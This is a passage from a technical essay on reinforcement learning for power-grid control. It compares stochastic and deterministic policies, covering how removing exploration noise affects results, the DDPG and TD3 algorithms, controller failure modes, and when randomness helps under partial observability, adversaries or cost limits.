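leaving out the constants and the discount factor. This count leaves an additional error of up to $3L\sqrt d\,\sigma$ from removing the noise. To make that error as small as $\delta$, the designer must shrink $\sigma$ in proportion to $\delta$, and the number of runs then grows as $1/\delta^5$. Halving the error takes 32 times as many runs, compared with 8 times for a learner that keeps its noise fixed and accepts the gap. Under the weaker assumptions the factor is 128.

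These results also assume that the policy is nearly optimal wherever the gradient vanishes. An extra error term allows for some poor local optima, but that term isn't guaranteed to be small. Montenegro and colleagues present the analysis as proof that training can reach the best deterministic policy, not as a practical recipe for choosing $\sigma$.

Experiments on three simulated robots, Swimmer, Hopper and HalfCheetah, tested the trade-off. They covered five variances from 0.01 to 100 for each robot and each kind of noise, with 2,000 updates of 100 runs each and five repetitions of every experiment. The gap between the noisy and noise-free returns widened as the noise increased, as the theory predicts. Intermediate noise, with a variance of 1 or 10 depending on the robot and the method, produced the best noise-free policies. On a much simpler linear control problem, the best variance for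 parameter noise was 0.001. A variance that works for one system may therefore be wrong by a factor of thousands for another.

Parameter noise did better on Swimmer, which had 16 parameters and runs of 200 steps. Action noise did better on Hopper and HalfCheetah, which had 33 and 102 parameters and runs of 100 steps. This fits the theory, in which parameter noise does worse with more parameters and action noise does worse with longer runs. When Montenegro and colleagues replaced Swimmer's linear policy with a neural network of 1,344 parameters, parameter noise produced a worse policy.

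Grid controllers tend to have both difficulties. Subramanian and colleagues' controller for a small test grid took 324 numbers as input, so even a linear rule with a single continuous output would need 324 parameters, about three times as many as one for HalfCheetah. Runs in *RL for Mitigating Cascading Failures* last up to 8,062 steps, about 40 times as long as Swimmer's.

### Reducing the noise during training

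Most practitioners change the noise as training proceeds. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods with Dynamic Stochasticity*, analyse two ways of doing so. In the first, the designer fixes a schedule in advance. Training proceeds in phases numbered from $p=0$, with noise

$$\sigma_p=\sigma_{\max}(p+1)^{-y},$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the initial noise and $y$ controls how fast it falls. Each phase starts from the policy that the previous one found. The number of runs still grows as $1/\delta^5$, so the schedule doesn't improve the theoretical rate, but the learner no longer has to start with tiny noise.

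The second way is to treat $\sigma$ as another parameter and adjust it by gradient, which is common with Gaussian policies. This weakens the guarantee for anyone who plans to remove the noise, because the learner approaches the best *stochastic* policy, and the designer doesn't know until training ends how much noise that policy will have. If much remains, removing it may make performance much worse.

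The 2025 experiments compare both approaches on Swimmer. The slow schedule lowers $\sigma$ from 1 to 0.04 over 25 phases of 200 updates. The fast schedule changes $\sigma$ after every update and ends at 0.014. The table gives the return after removing the noise, its standard deviation over five repetitions, and how much the removal changed the return.

| Noise on | How the noise changes | Return without noise | Change on removal |
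|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Slow schedule | 61.1 ± 1.1 | −0.12 |
| Parameters | Learned | 61.4 ± 2.7 | −0.21 |
| Parameters | Fast schedule | 60.4 ± 2.3 | −0.27 |
| Actions | Slow schedule | 28.9 ± 9.9 | +0.44 |
| Actions | Learned | 49.8 ± 13.4 | −1.19 |
| Actions | Fast schedule | 29.2 ± 8.7 | +0.33 |

Removing the noise changed the return by less than 3% in every case. The choice of training method mattered far more. With action noise, the learners that followed a noise schedule got stuck in poor local optima, while the learner that adjusted its own noise did about 70% better, even after its return fell by 1.19 when the noise was removed. Montenegro and colleagues conclude that scheduling the noise reduces the loss from removing it. Both schedules did so with action noise, but with parameter noise the loss was slightly larger with the fast schedule than with learned noise.

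Switching off the noise at deployment works well for a smooth robotic task. If training also limits an average cost, removing the noise changes that cost too, so designers have to check it separately.

### What happens at a trip threshold

A line's trip threshold violates the smoothness assumption behind this theory. The return can jump at the threshold, so no finite $L$ exists there and the bound doesn't limit the loss from removing the noise.

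This does not mean that the loss must be large. At 240 MW, the three-line grid needs a redispatch of at least 40 MW to be N-1 secure. Suppose that each megawatt of redispatch costs 1 and that falling short of 40 MW costs 1,000. If the controller trains with Gaussian noise of 5 MW around a mean of $m$, its expected cost is

$$m+1000\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{40-m}{5}\right),$$

which is lowest at $m\approx54.8$. With the noise on, this controller still falls short about once in 650 draws. With the noise off, it never does, but it always buys 14.8 MW more than it needs. Training with noise of 1 MW instead would put the mean at about 43.5 MW. The noise in training thus leaves a safety margin in the deployed policy, which can also absorb small measurement errors.

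The outcome is very different when the bad actions lie between two groups of good ones. Some hydroelectric turbines vibrate in a certain range of output and should not run there. Suppose a schedule calls for an output in the middle of such a range, which extends 5 MW to either side. The penalty is 100 for running inside the range and $0.01x^2$ for deviating from the schedule by $x$ megawatts.

If the controller trains with noise of 30 MW, the best mean output is the middle of the forbidden range. Most sampled outputs fall outside the range, and the average penalty is about 22. When the designer removes the noise, the turbine always runs in the middle of the range and the penalty rises to 100. A deterministic controller could have run the turbine just outside the range, with a penalty of about 0.25.

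Reducing the noise gradually during training would help here. Once the noise falls below about 27 MW, the middle of the range is no longer the best mean, and the learner moves to one side. If the designer instead keeps the noise large and switches it off in a single step at the end, the learner has no chance to make this correction.

### Switching actions

For switching operations, which have no intermediate values, always taking the most probable action changes the policy's behaviour little if that action already has a probability near 1, but can change it a lot if the probabilities are spread out.

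In the control-room example, the trained network does nothing with a probability of 72% and redispatches with a probability of 26.5%. If it faces ten such decisions, only about 4% of sampled runs will take the most probable action every time. The deterministic controller always takes that action, so it follows a course that rarely occurred in training, and good results from sampled runs are weak evidence that it will work.

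In this state the grid is not N-1 secure and needs the redispatch. The sampled controller redispatches after about four decisions on average and has an 84% chance of doing so within half an hour. The deterministic controller does nothing for as long as the state lasts. Training may even have made waiting the most probable action because the sampled policy usually redispatched soon afterwards, which no longer happens once the designer removes the randomness.

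Parameter-based exploration partly avoids the mismatch between noisy training and noise-free deployment. Each training run already uses a deterministic rule, so the training data include what happens when a controller waits forever. However, the method has difficulty with large networks, as it did in the Swimmer experiments.

### Ten visits to the same state

Suppose that a controller visits a critical state ten times and chooses the right switching operation with a probability of 99.9% each time. The chance of at least one mistake is

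$$1-0.999^{10}\approx 1\%.$$

In this case, switching off the randomness removes the whole risk, because the deterministic policy always chooses the most probable action, which is the right one.

A controller's reported accuracy of 99.9% may be an average over many states. The controller might always act correctly in 999 states out of 1,000 and always act wrongly in the remaining one. Removing the randomness would then change nothing, and the controller would still make a mistake on every visit to the bad state.

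In other states, removing the randomness makes things worse. If a policy gives the right action a probability of 45% and a wrong one 55%, the deterministic version always takes the wrong one because it is more probable, while the sampled version takes the right one on 45% of visits. When one correct operation is enough to relieve an overload, the sampled version will probably relieve it if nothing irreversible happens first, but the deterministic version will not.

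A deterministic mistake is easier to find because a tester who tries the bad state once will see it, whereas a mistake with a probability of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials to show up with 95% confidence. The tester still has to find that state. A deterministic policy is certain to repeat its action only when its inputs are identical, and grid measurements hardly ever repeat exactly. In practice, the policy is wrong in a region of similar states, and small measurement errors can carry the controller into or out of that region.

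### Eight Atari games

Jang and colleagues compared the two versions on tasks with discrete actions. They trained five PPO agents on each of eight Atari games, for 10 million steps per agent, and tested every agent under eleven rules for choosing actions, with 100 episodes per rule. One rule always took the most probable action. Five sampled from a softmax with the action scores divided by a *temperature* of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 or 10. A temperature of 1 reproduces the trained policy, and lower values concentrate the probability on the best-scoring actions. The other five rules flattened the distribution in a different way, removed the one or two least likely actions, or did both.

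The table compares the deterministic version with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1. The lowest score is the worst single episode.

| Game | Mean, deterministic | Mean, sampled | Lowest, deterministic | Lowest, sampled | Best mean under any rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,008 | 1,056 | 470 | 330 | 1,106 (temperature 0.5) |
| Boxing | 98.2 | 96.6 | 89 | 62 | 98.2 (deterministic) |
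| Breakout | 154 | 205 | 6 | 21 | 242 (temperature 0.5) |
| Enduro | 775 | 678 | 415 | 197 | 787 (temperature 0.1) |
| Freeway | 21.4 | 22.0 | 19 | 18 | 22.1 (least likely action removed) |
| Kung-Fu Master | 22,803 | 13,740 | 3,400 | 5,800 | 31,318 (temperature 0.1) |
| Pong | 21.0 | 20.8 | 21 | 14 | 21.0 (deterministic) |
| Qbert | 3,894 | 2,405 | 800 | 125 | 3,894 (deterministic) |

Jang and colleagues emphasize that at least one random rule beat the deterministic one in five of the eight games. But this count favors randomness, because any of ten random rules could beat the single deterministic one. Some of the wins are also small. In Enduro, the 12-point difference is about as large as the uncertainty in the comparison. The deterministic rule had a higher mean score than ordinary sampling in five games, and its worst episode was better in six. The worst episode matters more for a system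 in which one bad run can cause a blackout.

Breakout and Kung-Fu Master are the clearest exceptions. In Breakout, a temperature of 0.5 raised the mean score by 57% over the deterministic version. In Kung-Fu Master, ordinary sampling lowered the mean by 40%, but a temperature of 0.1 raised it by 37%. Jang and colleagues suggest that a little randomness helped the agents escape repetitive loops, although they did not test this explanation directly.

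In Pong, the deterministic agents scored the maximum of 21 in every episode. According to the paper's abstract, randomness raised the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) from 0.00 to 2.90. The 2.90 comes from sampling from a heavily flattened distribution, where the mean score was close to zero, which inflates the ratio. Under ordinary sampling, the coefficient was 0.03.

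Jang and colleagues also try to explain why randomness hurts. For actions that an agent considered unlikely, they measured the *temporal-difference error*,

$$r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

which compares what happened after one step with the value $V$ that the agent had predicted. In Kung-Fu Master at a temperature of 2, the error averaged −10.7 for the least likely actions. They conclude that the agents' value estimates are too optimistic in situations that rarely occurred in training.

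The negative errors indicate that the unlikely actions were mostly bad, which is a reason to stop sampling them whatever the quality of the value estimates. They do not show that the value estimates are inaccurate. $V(s_t)$ is an average over the actions the trained policy would take, so a worse-than-average action produces a negative error even if $V$ is perfectly accurate.

They advise treating the amount of randomness as a setting and tuning it on runs separate from the final test. A low temperature can remove most of the worst actions without removing every alternative. In the control-room example, a temperature of 0.5 would reduce the probability of opening line A from 0.5% to 0.004%. If the state never changed, the controller would open the line about once in 87 days instead of once in 17 hours, and it would still redispatch in 12% of its decisions.

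## Learning a deterministic controller from the start

When a designer switches off the noise after training, the learner has never directly optimized the deployed policy. Some algorithms avoid this by keeping the policy deterministic throughout. They still add noise to the actions during training, because the learner has to try alternatives, but every update aims to improve the noise-free policy.

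### The deterministic policy gradient

Researchers once believed that such an update was impossible without a model of the system. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that it is possible for continuous actions. For a deterministic policy $\mu_\theta$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\mu_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\,\nabla_a Q^\mu(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\Big],$$

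where $Q^\mu(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The second factor tells the learner how the return would change if the action were slightly larger. The first converts that into a change in the policy's parameters.

Suppose the controller redispatches $\theta$ megawatts for every megawatt above 200 on the three lines. At 240 MW, the redispatch is $40\theta$, so the first factor is 40. If one more megawatt of redispatch would raise the return by 0.3, this state contributes $40\times0.3=12$ to the gradient. If one more megawatt at 220 MW would lower the return by 0.1, that state contributes $20\times(-0.1)=-2$. If both states are equally common, the average is 5, so the learner increases $\theta$.

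Changing $\theta$ also changes which states the grid visits, but the formula has no term for this. This is because changing $\theta$ affects a state's value both through the action taken now and through the value of the next state. The next state's value changes in the same two ways, and so on for each later state. Expanding these values in turn leaves a sum of the changes through the actions, over all the states the policy visits, which is the expectation in the formula.

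Silver and colleagues also prove that the ordinary policy gradient converges to the deterministic one as the policy's noise shrinks to zero. However, estimates of the ordinary gradient become less reliable as the noise shrinks. The deterministic formula averages only over states and doesn't need to compare sampled actions, so it can need fewer samples, particularly when an action has many components.

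The theorem requires the return to change smoothly with the action, and a trip threshold violates this. In the earlier redispatch example, each megawatt cost 1 and falling short of 40 MW cost another 1,000. The slope of that cost is the same on both sides of 40 MW, so following the exact gradient reduces redispatch at 45 MW and also at 39 MW, where the controller has just lost N-1 security. A neural network that estimates $Q$ will usually turn the jump into a steep slope, which pushes the controller back above 40 MW, but it can learn that slope only if the training data contain actions on both sides.

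### DDPG

*Deep deterministic policy gradient* (DDPG) applies the theorem with two neural networks. The *actor* is the policy $\mu$, and the *critic* estimates $Q$. University of Toronto lecture slides describe DDPG as the 2014 method extended with deep learning and with techniques borrowed from deep Q-learning. Training repeats five steps:

1. The controller takes the action $\mu(s)+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is exploration noise. It stores the state, action, reward and next state in a *replay buffer*.
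2. The learner draws a random batch from the buffer and computes a target for each entry, $y=r+\gamma Q'(s',\mu'(s'))$, where $Q'$ and $\mu'$ are slowly changing copies of the two networks.
3. It adjusts the critic so that $Q(s,a)$ moves closer to $y$.
4. It adjusts the actor in the direction given by the theorem, using the critic's slope in place of the true one.
5. It moves the two copies a small fraction of the way towards the current networks.

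The copies keep the targets from shifting with every update. Each update commonly moves a copy 0.5% of the way toward its network, so the copy would need about 138 updates to cover half the distance to a fixed network. As *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) explains, the actor replaces a search for the best action, which would be impractical to run in every state when actions are continuous.

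The noise in the first step reaches the equipment, so DDPG running on a live grid would send it random commands, just as PPO would. The only ways to avoid this are to stop learning or to get the data from elsewhere. Many implementations also begin with purely random actions to fill the buffer. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 such steps, which would take about 35 days at one action every five minutes.

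### TD3

DDPG's main weakness is that it trains its actor towards actions that the critic overestimates. If ten actions are equally good and the critic's estimate for each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the action with the highest estimate will look about 1.5 better than it is. The actor moves towards such actions, and their inflated values enter the critic's targets, which spreads the error to earlier states.

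*Twin delayed DDPG* (TD3) makes three changes. First, it trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the target:

$$y=r+\gamma\min_{i=1,2}Q'_i\big(s',\,\mu'(s')+\mathrm{clip}(\epsilon,-c,c)\big).$$

The lower of two estimates tends to underestimate the true value, but this does less harm than overestimation because training does not push the actor towards actions that look worse than they are. Second, the noise $\epsilon$ in the target makes the critics give similar values to similar actions, so the actor is less likely to move towards a narrow false peak. With actions scaled to lie between −1 and 1, a usual choice is a standard deviation of 0.2 and a limit $c$ of 0.5. This noise is used only to calculate the target and is not added to the actions sent to the equipment. Third, TD3 updates the actor less often than the critics, typically half as often, so that the critics' estimates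 can settle before they are used to update the actor.

For separate actions, such as opening line A or line B, there is no slope with respect to the action, so neither method applies directly. The usual deterministic counterpart is the *deep Q-network* (DQN), which estimates a value for each action and takes the action with the highest value. RPI's *Deterministic Policy Gradients*, a set of lecture slides, notes that Q-learning works well when there are finitely many actions. DQN also takes some random actions during learning but not at deployment.

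### Learning from another policy's data

A replay buffer lets the learner reuse old data, including data from policies other than the one it is improving. An operator could in principle train a deterministic controller on records of past control-room decisions, without taking any random actions on the grid. But the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the learner must correct or control the mismatch between the policy that produced the data and the one it is updating.

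Part of the mismatch comes from how Silver and colleagues adapt their gradient to another policy's data. They average over the states that policy visited and drop a term that is hard to estimate. A controller can then perform well in the recorded states and badly in the states its own actions lead to.

Actions missing from the data are a more serious problem. If operators never opened line A under heavy load, the critic's value for doing so is a guess. Silver and colleagues caution that replacing the true $Q$ with a learned one may produce a direction that does not improve the policy. They give conditions under which the error disappears, but general neural networks do not meet them. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) lists exploitation of critic errors and sensitivity to settings as common problems of deterministic policies.

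The amount of exploration noise is one such setting. Mahran, Gamal and El-Badawy (2025), in *Dynamic Entropy Tuning in Reinforcement Learning Low-Level Quadcopter Control*, trained TD3 to hold a simulated quadcopter at a fixed point. Its performance peaked and then declined as training continued, and raising the noise from 0.2 to 0.5 made the decline worse. A similar decline appeared when they added outside noise to *soft actor-critic* (SAC), a learner with a stochastic policy, but not when SAC used only its own randomness. This suggests the added noise was at least partly responsible, though the paper shows only one training curve for each version.

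### Counting failures as well as returns

SAC is the closest stochastic counterpart to TD3. Like TD3, it uses a replay buffer and two critics, but it keeps a distribution over actions and adds an entropy bonus to the return. Results on average return favor SAC overall, but not in every case. *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) reports a better overall score for SAC than for TD3 on 12 tasks, with ten training runs each. In *ProDVI* (2026), SAC scored higher on three simulated robots and TD3 on two.

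Average return can hide failures. Gu and colleagues trained SAC, DDPG and TD3 from scratch 50 times each on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulation with delayed effects and a partly hidden state. The controller had to raise an output from 50 to 70 while limiting energy use and wear. Each run had 35,000 training steps, including random ones, and ended with one 200-step test, scored by total return and by the average reward over the last ten steps.

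The TD3 and DDPG runs either solved the task or got stuck with a very low return. In one failed TD3 run, the controller drove the output to 100. SAC's returns varied widely without such a clear split. The best TD3 controller scored −204.92, well above the −291.56 of a conventional controller that left two of the three inputs at neutral. Gu and colleagues, who work for an industrial automation company, don't state how many runs failed, so the experiment shows that TD3 is unreliable here but not how often it fails.

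Chin, Venkateshkumar and Zhang (2026) report failure rates in *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control*. They trained controllers for a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline around one corner, and tested each on 30 random arrangements of rocks with exploration noise switched off. A run failed if the vehicle hit something, came too close to the pipe, flipped over, left the permitted area or ran out of time. The table includes TRPO, the method that PPO simplifies, and gives error as the root-mean-square error in the distance kept from the pipe.

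| Learner | Policy in training | Training steps | Success | Flips | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Stochastic | 20 million | 100% | 0% | 0.146 m |
| TRPO | Stochastic | 20 million | 100% | 0% | 0.142 m |
| TD3 | Deterministic | 9 million | 0% | 0% | 0.055 m |
| DDPG | Deterministic | 3 million | 63.3% | 30% | 0.375 m |

TD3 had the smallest error but never finished the route. The vehicle followed the first half of the pipe almost perfectly, then stopped at the corner and stayed there. The error covered only the part of the route it travelled, so stopping did not increase it.

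These numbers are weak evidence against deterministic learning in general. Chin and colleagues trained each controller once and gave the deterministic learners far fewer steps. If TD3 runs tend either to succeed or to get stuck, as they did for Gu and colleagues, one can learn little from a single run about how often each happens.

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) provides a fairer comparison, using an obstacle-avoidance experiment with 20 separately trained controllers for each learner. With the paper's modified reward, two SAC controllers and two TD3 controllers reached the goal in fewer than half of their test runs. The other 18 reached it safely in 94.6% of runs for SAC and 96.4% for TD3. Two other TD3 controllers initially failed to converge, and the experimenters retrained them with more frequent updates. Without that retraining, TD3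 might have had four failures in 20.

The type of policy also does not predict how well a controller copes with changed conditions. *RE-SAC* (2026) tested controllers on 40 variations of a task and reported the average return on the worst quarter. On the simulated robot Ant, SAC scored 1,093 and TD3 scored 274, but DSAC, a variant of SAC, scored 383. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a safety mechanism had to intervene at a rate of 38.6% for one fully trained DQN controller balancing a pole on a cart, while SAC avoided such collapses. However, DQN used discrete actions and SAC used continuous ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of determinism.

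### Bad runs in high-scoring controllers

A successful training run can still leave faults that ordinary tests miss. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, looked for such faults in controllers for two textbook problems, balancing a pendulum upright and swinging up a pole on a moving cart. For each problem, they trained a network with TD3 and derived simpler controllers from it in the form of a small network and short algebraic formulas.

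They then searched for *persistent solutions*, runs in which the system stays away from the desired position for the whole episode. An evolutionary algorithm tried different starting states and kept those that led to the largest penalties. For each bad run, a second program used interval arithmetic, which tracks every rounding error, to try to prove that the run was not a numerical accident.

The formulas had the worst faults. On the pendulum, two of them averaged scores of −165 and −207 over 200-step episodes, compared with −149 for the TD3 network. But the search found a starting state from which one formula scored −9,869.6 in 1,000 steps, the same score as a pendulum that hangs straight down and motionless throughout.

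The TD3 network did better but still had faults. In the training simulator, the worst pendulum run that the search found for it scored −426 in 1,000 steps, equivalent to hanging straight down for about 43 steps. Cyranka and colleagues also proved that the network could keep the pole on the cart swinging slightly forever, a mild fault because the pole stays nearly upright.

Halving the simulator's time step and changing its numerical scheme made the cart controller's faults much worse. This did not show in 100 ordinary episodes, where the TD3 network still averaged 761 with a standard deviation of only 18. But the search found a run that scored about −396,000 on a measure that also penalizes speed. The score was so low because the search did not apply the usual rule that ends an episode when the cart leaves its track.

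These problems have two and four state variables, far fewer than a power grid, yet the proofs were already difficult. For the TD3 network on the cart, the bounds on rounding error grew so large over a long run that the program could not certify the scores. The experiments nevertheless show that a deterministic controller can have a high average return and still fail every time it starts from certain states.

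### Do separately trained controllers behave alike?

The experiments above suggest that retraining a deterministic controller does not reliably reproduce its behaviour, even though the policy is repeatable once trained. Gu and colleagues changed only the random elements of training between their 50 runs, and the results ranged from near-optimal control to complete failure. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Henderson and colleagues in which changing only the random seed produced learning curves that did not overlap.

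Most of this evidence concerns scores, but two controllers with equal returns may take different actions. For instance, they may relieve the same overload through different substations, and an operator would notice the difference.

*Beyond Expected Return* measures behaviour as well as return, but across repeated runs of one policy. It reports 256 runs of each trained policy on the simulated robots Ant and HalfCheetah, with noise in the sensors, the motors or other parts of the system. SAC acted without sampling in these tests, so both SAC and TD3 were deterministic. The paper measures the spread in return as the median distance of a run's return from the policy's median.

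TD3 had the smaller spread in seven of ten settings, and SAC had the higher average return in six. With noise in Ant's motors, the spread was 108 for TD3 and 119 for SAC. Evolution strategies, a method that perturbs the policy's parameters during training, had a spread of 0.87 but also a lower average return. The spread in Ant's behaviour, measured by how long each foot touched the ground, followed a similar pattern. The training method therefore greatly affected a policy's consistency, even though every policy in the test was deterministic.

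### Finding and fixing a repeatable fault

If a deterministic controller wrongly opens line A in a state that occurs at every winter evening peak, it will repeat the error every winter evening until someone intervenes. This repeatability helps an operator only if engineers use it to find and remove the fault.

Once engineers know the bad state, a deterministic controller helps them test a fix. They can replay the state, change the controller and replay the state again, and one run shows whether the change worked there. With a stochastic controller, one run without a failure is weak evidence that the change worked. Engineers can read the probability of a single wrong action from the network's output, but if the damage requires an unlucky sequence of actions, they have to simulate the controller from that state many times.

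Finding the state is harder. If a deterministic controller always errs in one state out of 1,000, a tester who picks states at random needs about 3,000 tests to be 95% sure of seeing the error. The number is the same for a controller that errs with a probability of 0.1% in every state. Determinism helps when testers search systematically, as Cyranka and colleagues did, because each starting state then has one exact score if the simulator is also deterministic. The search can then move towards worse scores without averaging over repeated runs.

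Repairing the fault by retraining creates a new controller, which may have new faults elsewhere. Gu and colleagues avoided this after noticing that their best TD3 controller held two of its three inputs constant. They set those two to constants by hand and left the third to a conventional controller. The combination scored −203.46, as good as the best TD3 run, and no longer depended on luck in training. It worked because two numbers were enough to describe what TD3 had learned, which is unlikely for a controller that has to choose different switching operations as the grid changes.

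Engineers who do retrain can keep every known bad state as a permanent test, which a deterministic controller passes or fails in a single run. These tests protect the grid only from faults engineers have already found. If a bad state first occurs on the real grid, the cascade is just as large as if the controller had chosen the same action at random.

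## Reasons to keep some randomness in a deployed controller

A deterministic policy is guaranteed to match the best stochastic one only if the controller observes the full state, no opponent is planning against it, and there is no limit on average cost. If any of these conditions fails, the best policy may have to be stochastic. Supporters of stochastic policies also argue that rewarding randomness during training may produce a policy that copes better when the system changes.

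### States that look alike

Suppose a line is overloaded and the controller can relieve it by turning a transformer setting up or down. The right direction depends on a breaker whose position indicator has failed. An interlock blocks any command in the wrong direction, so a wrong choice has no effect and the measurements stay the same.

A deterministic policy that uses only the current measurements repeats the same command every five minutes, so in one of the two states it never relieves the overload. A policy that picks each command by a fair coin toss has a 50% chance of success at each attempt, so it needs two attempts on average in either state.

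In a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), the controller receives an observation that may not identify the state. States that produce the same observation are *aliased*, and a policy that uses only the latest observation is *memoryless*. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin, 2025) cites a proof that in some POMDPs the best stochastic memoryless policy is arbitrarily better than the best deterministic one. The best policy may choose some actions more often than others. In an example from Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996), an agent that cannot tell one stretch of hallway from another does best by going east with probability $2-\sqrt2$, about 59%, and west otherwise.

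State aliasing, where several states produce the same observation, justifies much less randomness than a softmax policy contains. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) proves that a designer can make any memoryless policy deterministic on every observation that only one state can produce, without lowering the expected reward. Randomness therefore helps only where states are aliased, and even there it can do harm.

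*Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) has an example with three aliased states in which the controller can go up or down. If the states are equally likely, always going up succeeds with probability 2/3. A controller that goes up with a probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1 is certain to succeed eventually from two of the states, but succeeds only with probability $p$ from the third, where a wrong move is final. Its overall chance of success is $(2+p)/3$, or 99.7% for $p=0.99$. But with $p=0.99$, it takes 100 draws on average to go down when it needs to. At five minutes per draw, that is more than eight hours, which is longer than an overloaded line will last.

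Memory removes most of the need for randomness. A controller that remembers its last command can turn the transformer up and, if nothing changes, turn it down, which takes 1.5 attempts on average and never more than two. If the line trips after two failed attempts, a controller that chooses the direction by coin toss each time trips it in a quarter of cases, while the controller with memory never does.

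A controller can sometimes do well without randomness by using a simple counter to switch between rules. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) describes a chain of positions, many of which look alike, where a wrong action sends the controller back to the start. The best deterministic policy that applies one fixed rule to the current observation earns 4.02 out of a possible 10. Cycling through three rules earns 7.48, and cycling through nine earns 9.61. Longer cycles are not always better, since the best cycle of four earns only 6.18.

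The general solution is to keep a *belief*, a probability for each possible state, and update it after every action and observation. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) explains that a POMDP becomes a fully observed problem if one treats the belief as the state, so a deterministic policy can again be optimal. However, there are infinitely many beliefs, and no algorithm can find the optimal policy for every POMDP. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) points out that memoryless policies need far fewer parameters and less computation. Finding the best randomized one is still NP-hard, though, so no known method solves large cases efficiently. In practice, designers usually give the controller a short history of measurements or a network with internal memory.

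Neither random choice nor memory of failed attempts helps if the first wrong command trips the line. A coin flip between two commands picks the wrong one half the time, and the controller can remember the failure only after the line has tripped. The operator needs better information before acting, such as a second sensor on the breaker.

### Opponents who can predict the controller

Suppose a repair crew can protect one of two substations each night, and an attacker will strike one of them. A successful attack cuts off 90 MW of demand at substation A or 60 MW at substation B. An attack on the protected substation fails. If the crew always protects A, an attacker who knows this strikes B and cuts off 60 MW. If the crew always protects B, the loss is 90 MW.

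A *mixed strategy*, which chooses at random with fixed probabilities, does better. Let $q$ be the probability of protecting A. The expected loss is $90(1-q)$ if the attacker chooses A and $60q$ if the attacker chooses B. At $q=0.6$, both are 36 MW. Knowing the probabilities doesn't help the attacker without also knowing the night's draw.

*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) argues that random policies are harder to exploit, and notes that Nash's theorem on the existence of equilibria in games depends on mixed strategies. It adds that stochastic policies eventually try every sequence of actions, so they can find rewards that a policy repeating the same choice would miss. On a power grid, trying every sequence is a drawback because some sequences cause blackouts.

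A mixed strategy helps against an attacker who knows the defender's habits but must choose a target before learning where the crew is that night, for instance by setting a timer in malicious software. An intruder who reads control-room data in real time can see where the crew is and strike the other substation. The 60:40 mixture then loses 72 MW on average, compared with 60 MW for always protecting A. Defenders who can see the attack coming don't need to mix, because they can send the crew to the right place every time. Lightning gives no reason to mix either, because where it strikes doesn't depend on the defender's strategy.

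Neither of the crew's choices endangers the grid by itself, which is another difference from random switching. An operator who wants to be unpredictable can choose randomly between two N-1 secure grid configurations. This requires giving every insecure configuration a probability of exactly zero, which an ordinary softmax does not do. The operator must also keep the random numbers secret until the controller has used them.

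An attacker who falsifies measurements may be able to shift the policy's probabilities, for example raising the chance of opening line A from 0.5% to 95%. The remaining randomness would then protect the grid only about once in 20 attempts.

### A limit on average cost

A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) adds one or more costs to the ordinary problem, each with its own limit. In the usual version, which Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025) use in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, the limits apply to expected costs:

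$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le b_i\ \text{ for every } i,$$

where $c_i$ is the $i$-th cost and $b_i$ its limit. These are average constraints, so a single run may exceed the limit.

Take a single decision between a risky action, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, and a safe action, with a reward of 4 and no cost. The expected cost may not exceed 0.2. Always taking the risky action breaks the limit, so the best deterministic policy takes the safe one and earns 4. A policy that takes the risky action with a probability of 20% has an expected cost of exactly 0.2 and earns

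$$0.2\times10+0.8\times4=5.2 .$$

Adding a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost does not let a deterministic policy reproduce this result. The risky action is worth $10-\lambda$, so the controller always takes it when $\lambda$ is below 6 and never takes it when $\lambda$ is above 6. At $\lambda = 6$ the two actions are worth the same, and only the limit determines how often to take each.

Larger problems need little randomness. With finitely many states and actions, a designer can solve a constrained Markov decision process as a linear program whose unknowns are how often the controller takes each action in each state. The program has one balance equation per state and one inequality per cost limit. If a solution exists, there is an optimal one with no more nonzero unknowns than constraints. Each state the controller visits needs at least one action, so there is at most one extra action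 per cost limit across all states. With one cost limit, some optimal policy therefore randomizes between two actions in at most one state and is deterministic everywhere else.

If the cost in the example is a blackout, the 20:80 mixture causes one in a fifth of decisions. An operator who faced the decision once a week would have about ten blackouts a year. Tightening the limit reduces both the number of blackouts and the benefit of mixing. With a limit of $b$, the mixture's average reward is $4+6b$. At $b=0.0001$, or one blackout in 10,000 decisions, that is 4.0006, only 0.015% more than the safe action alone.

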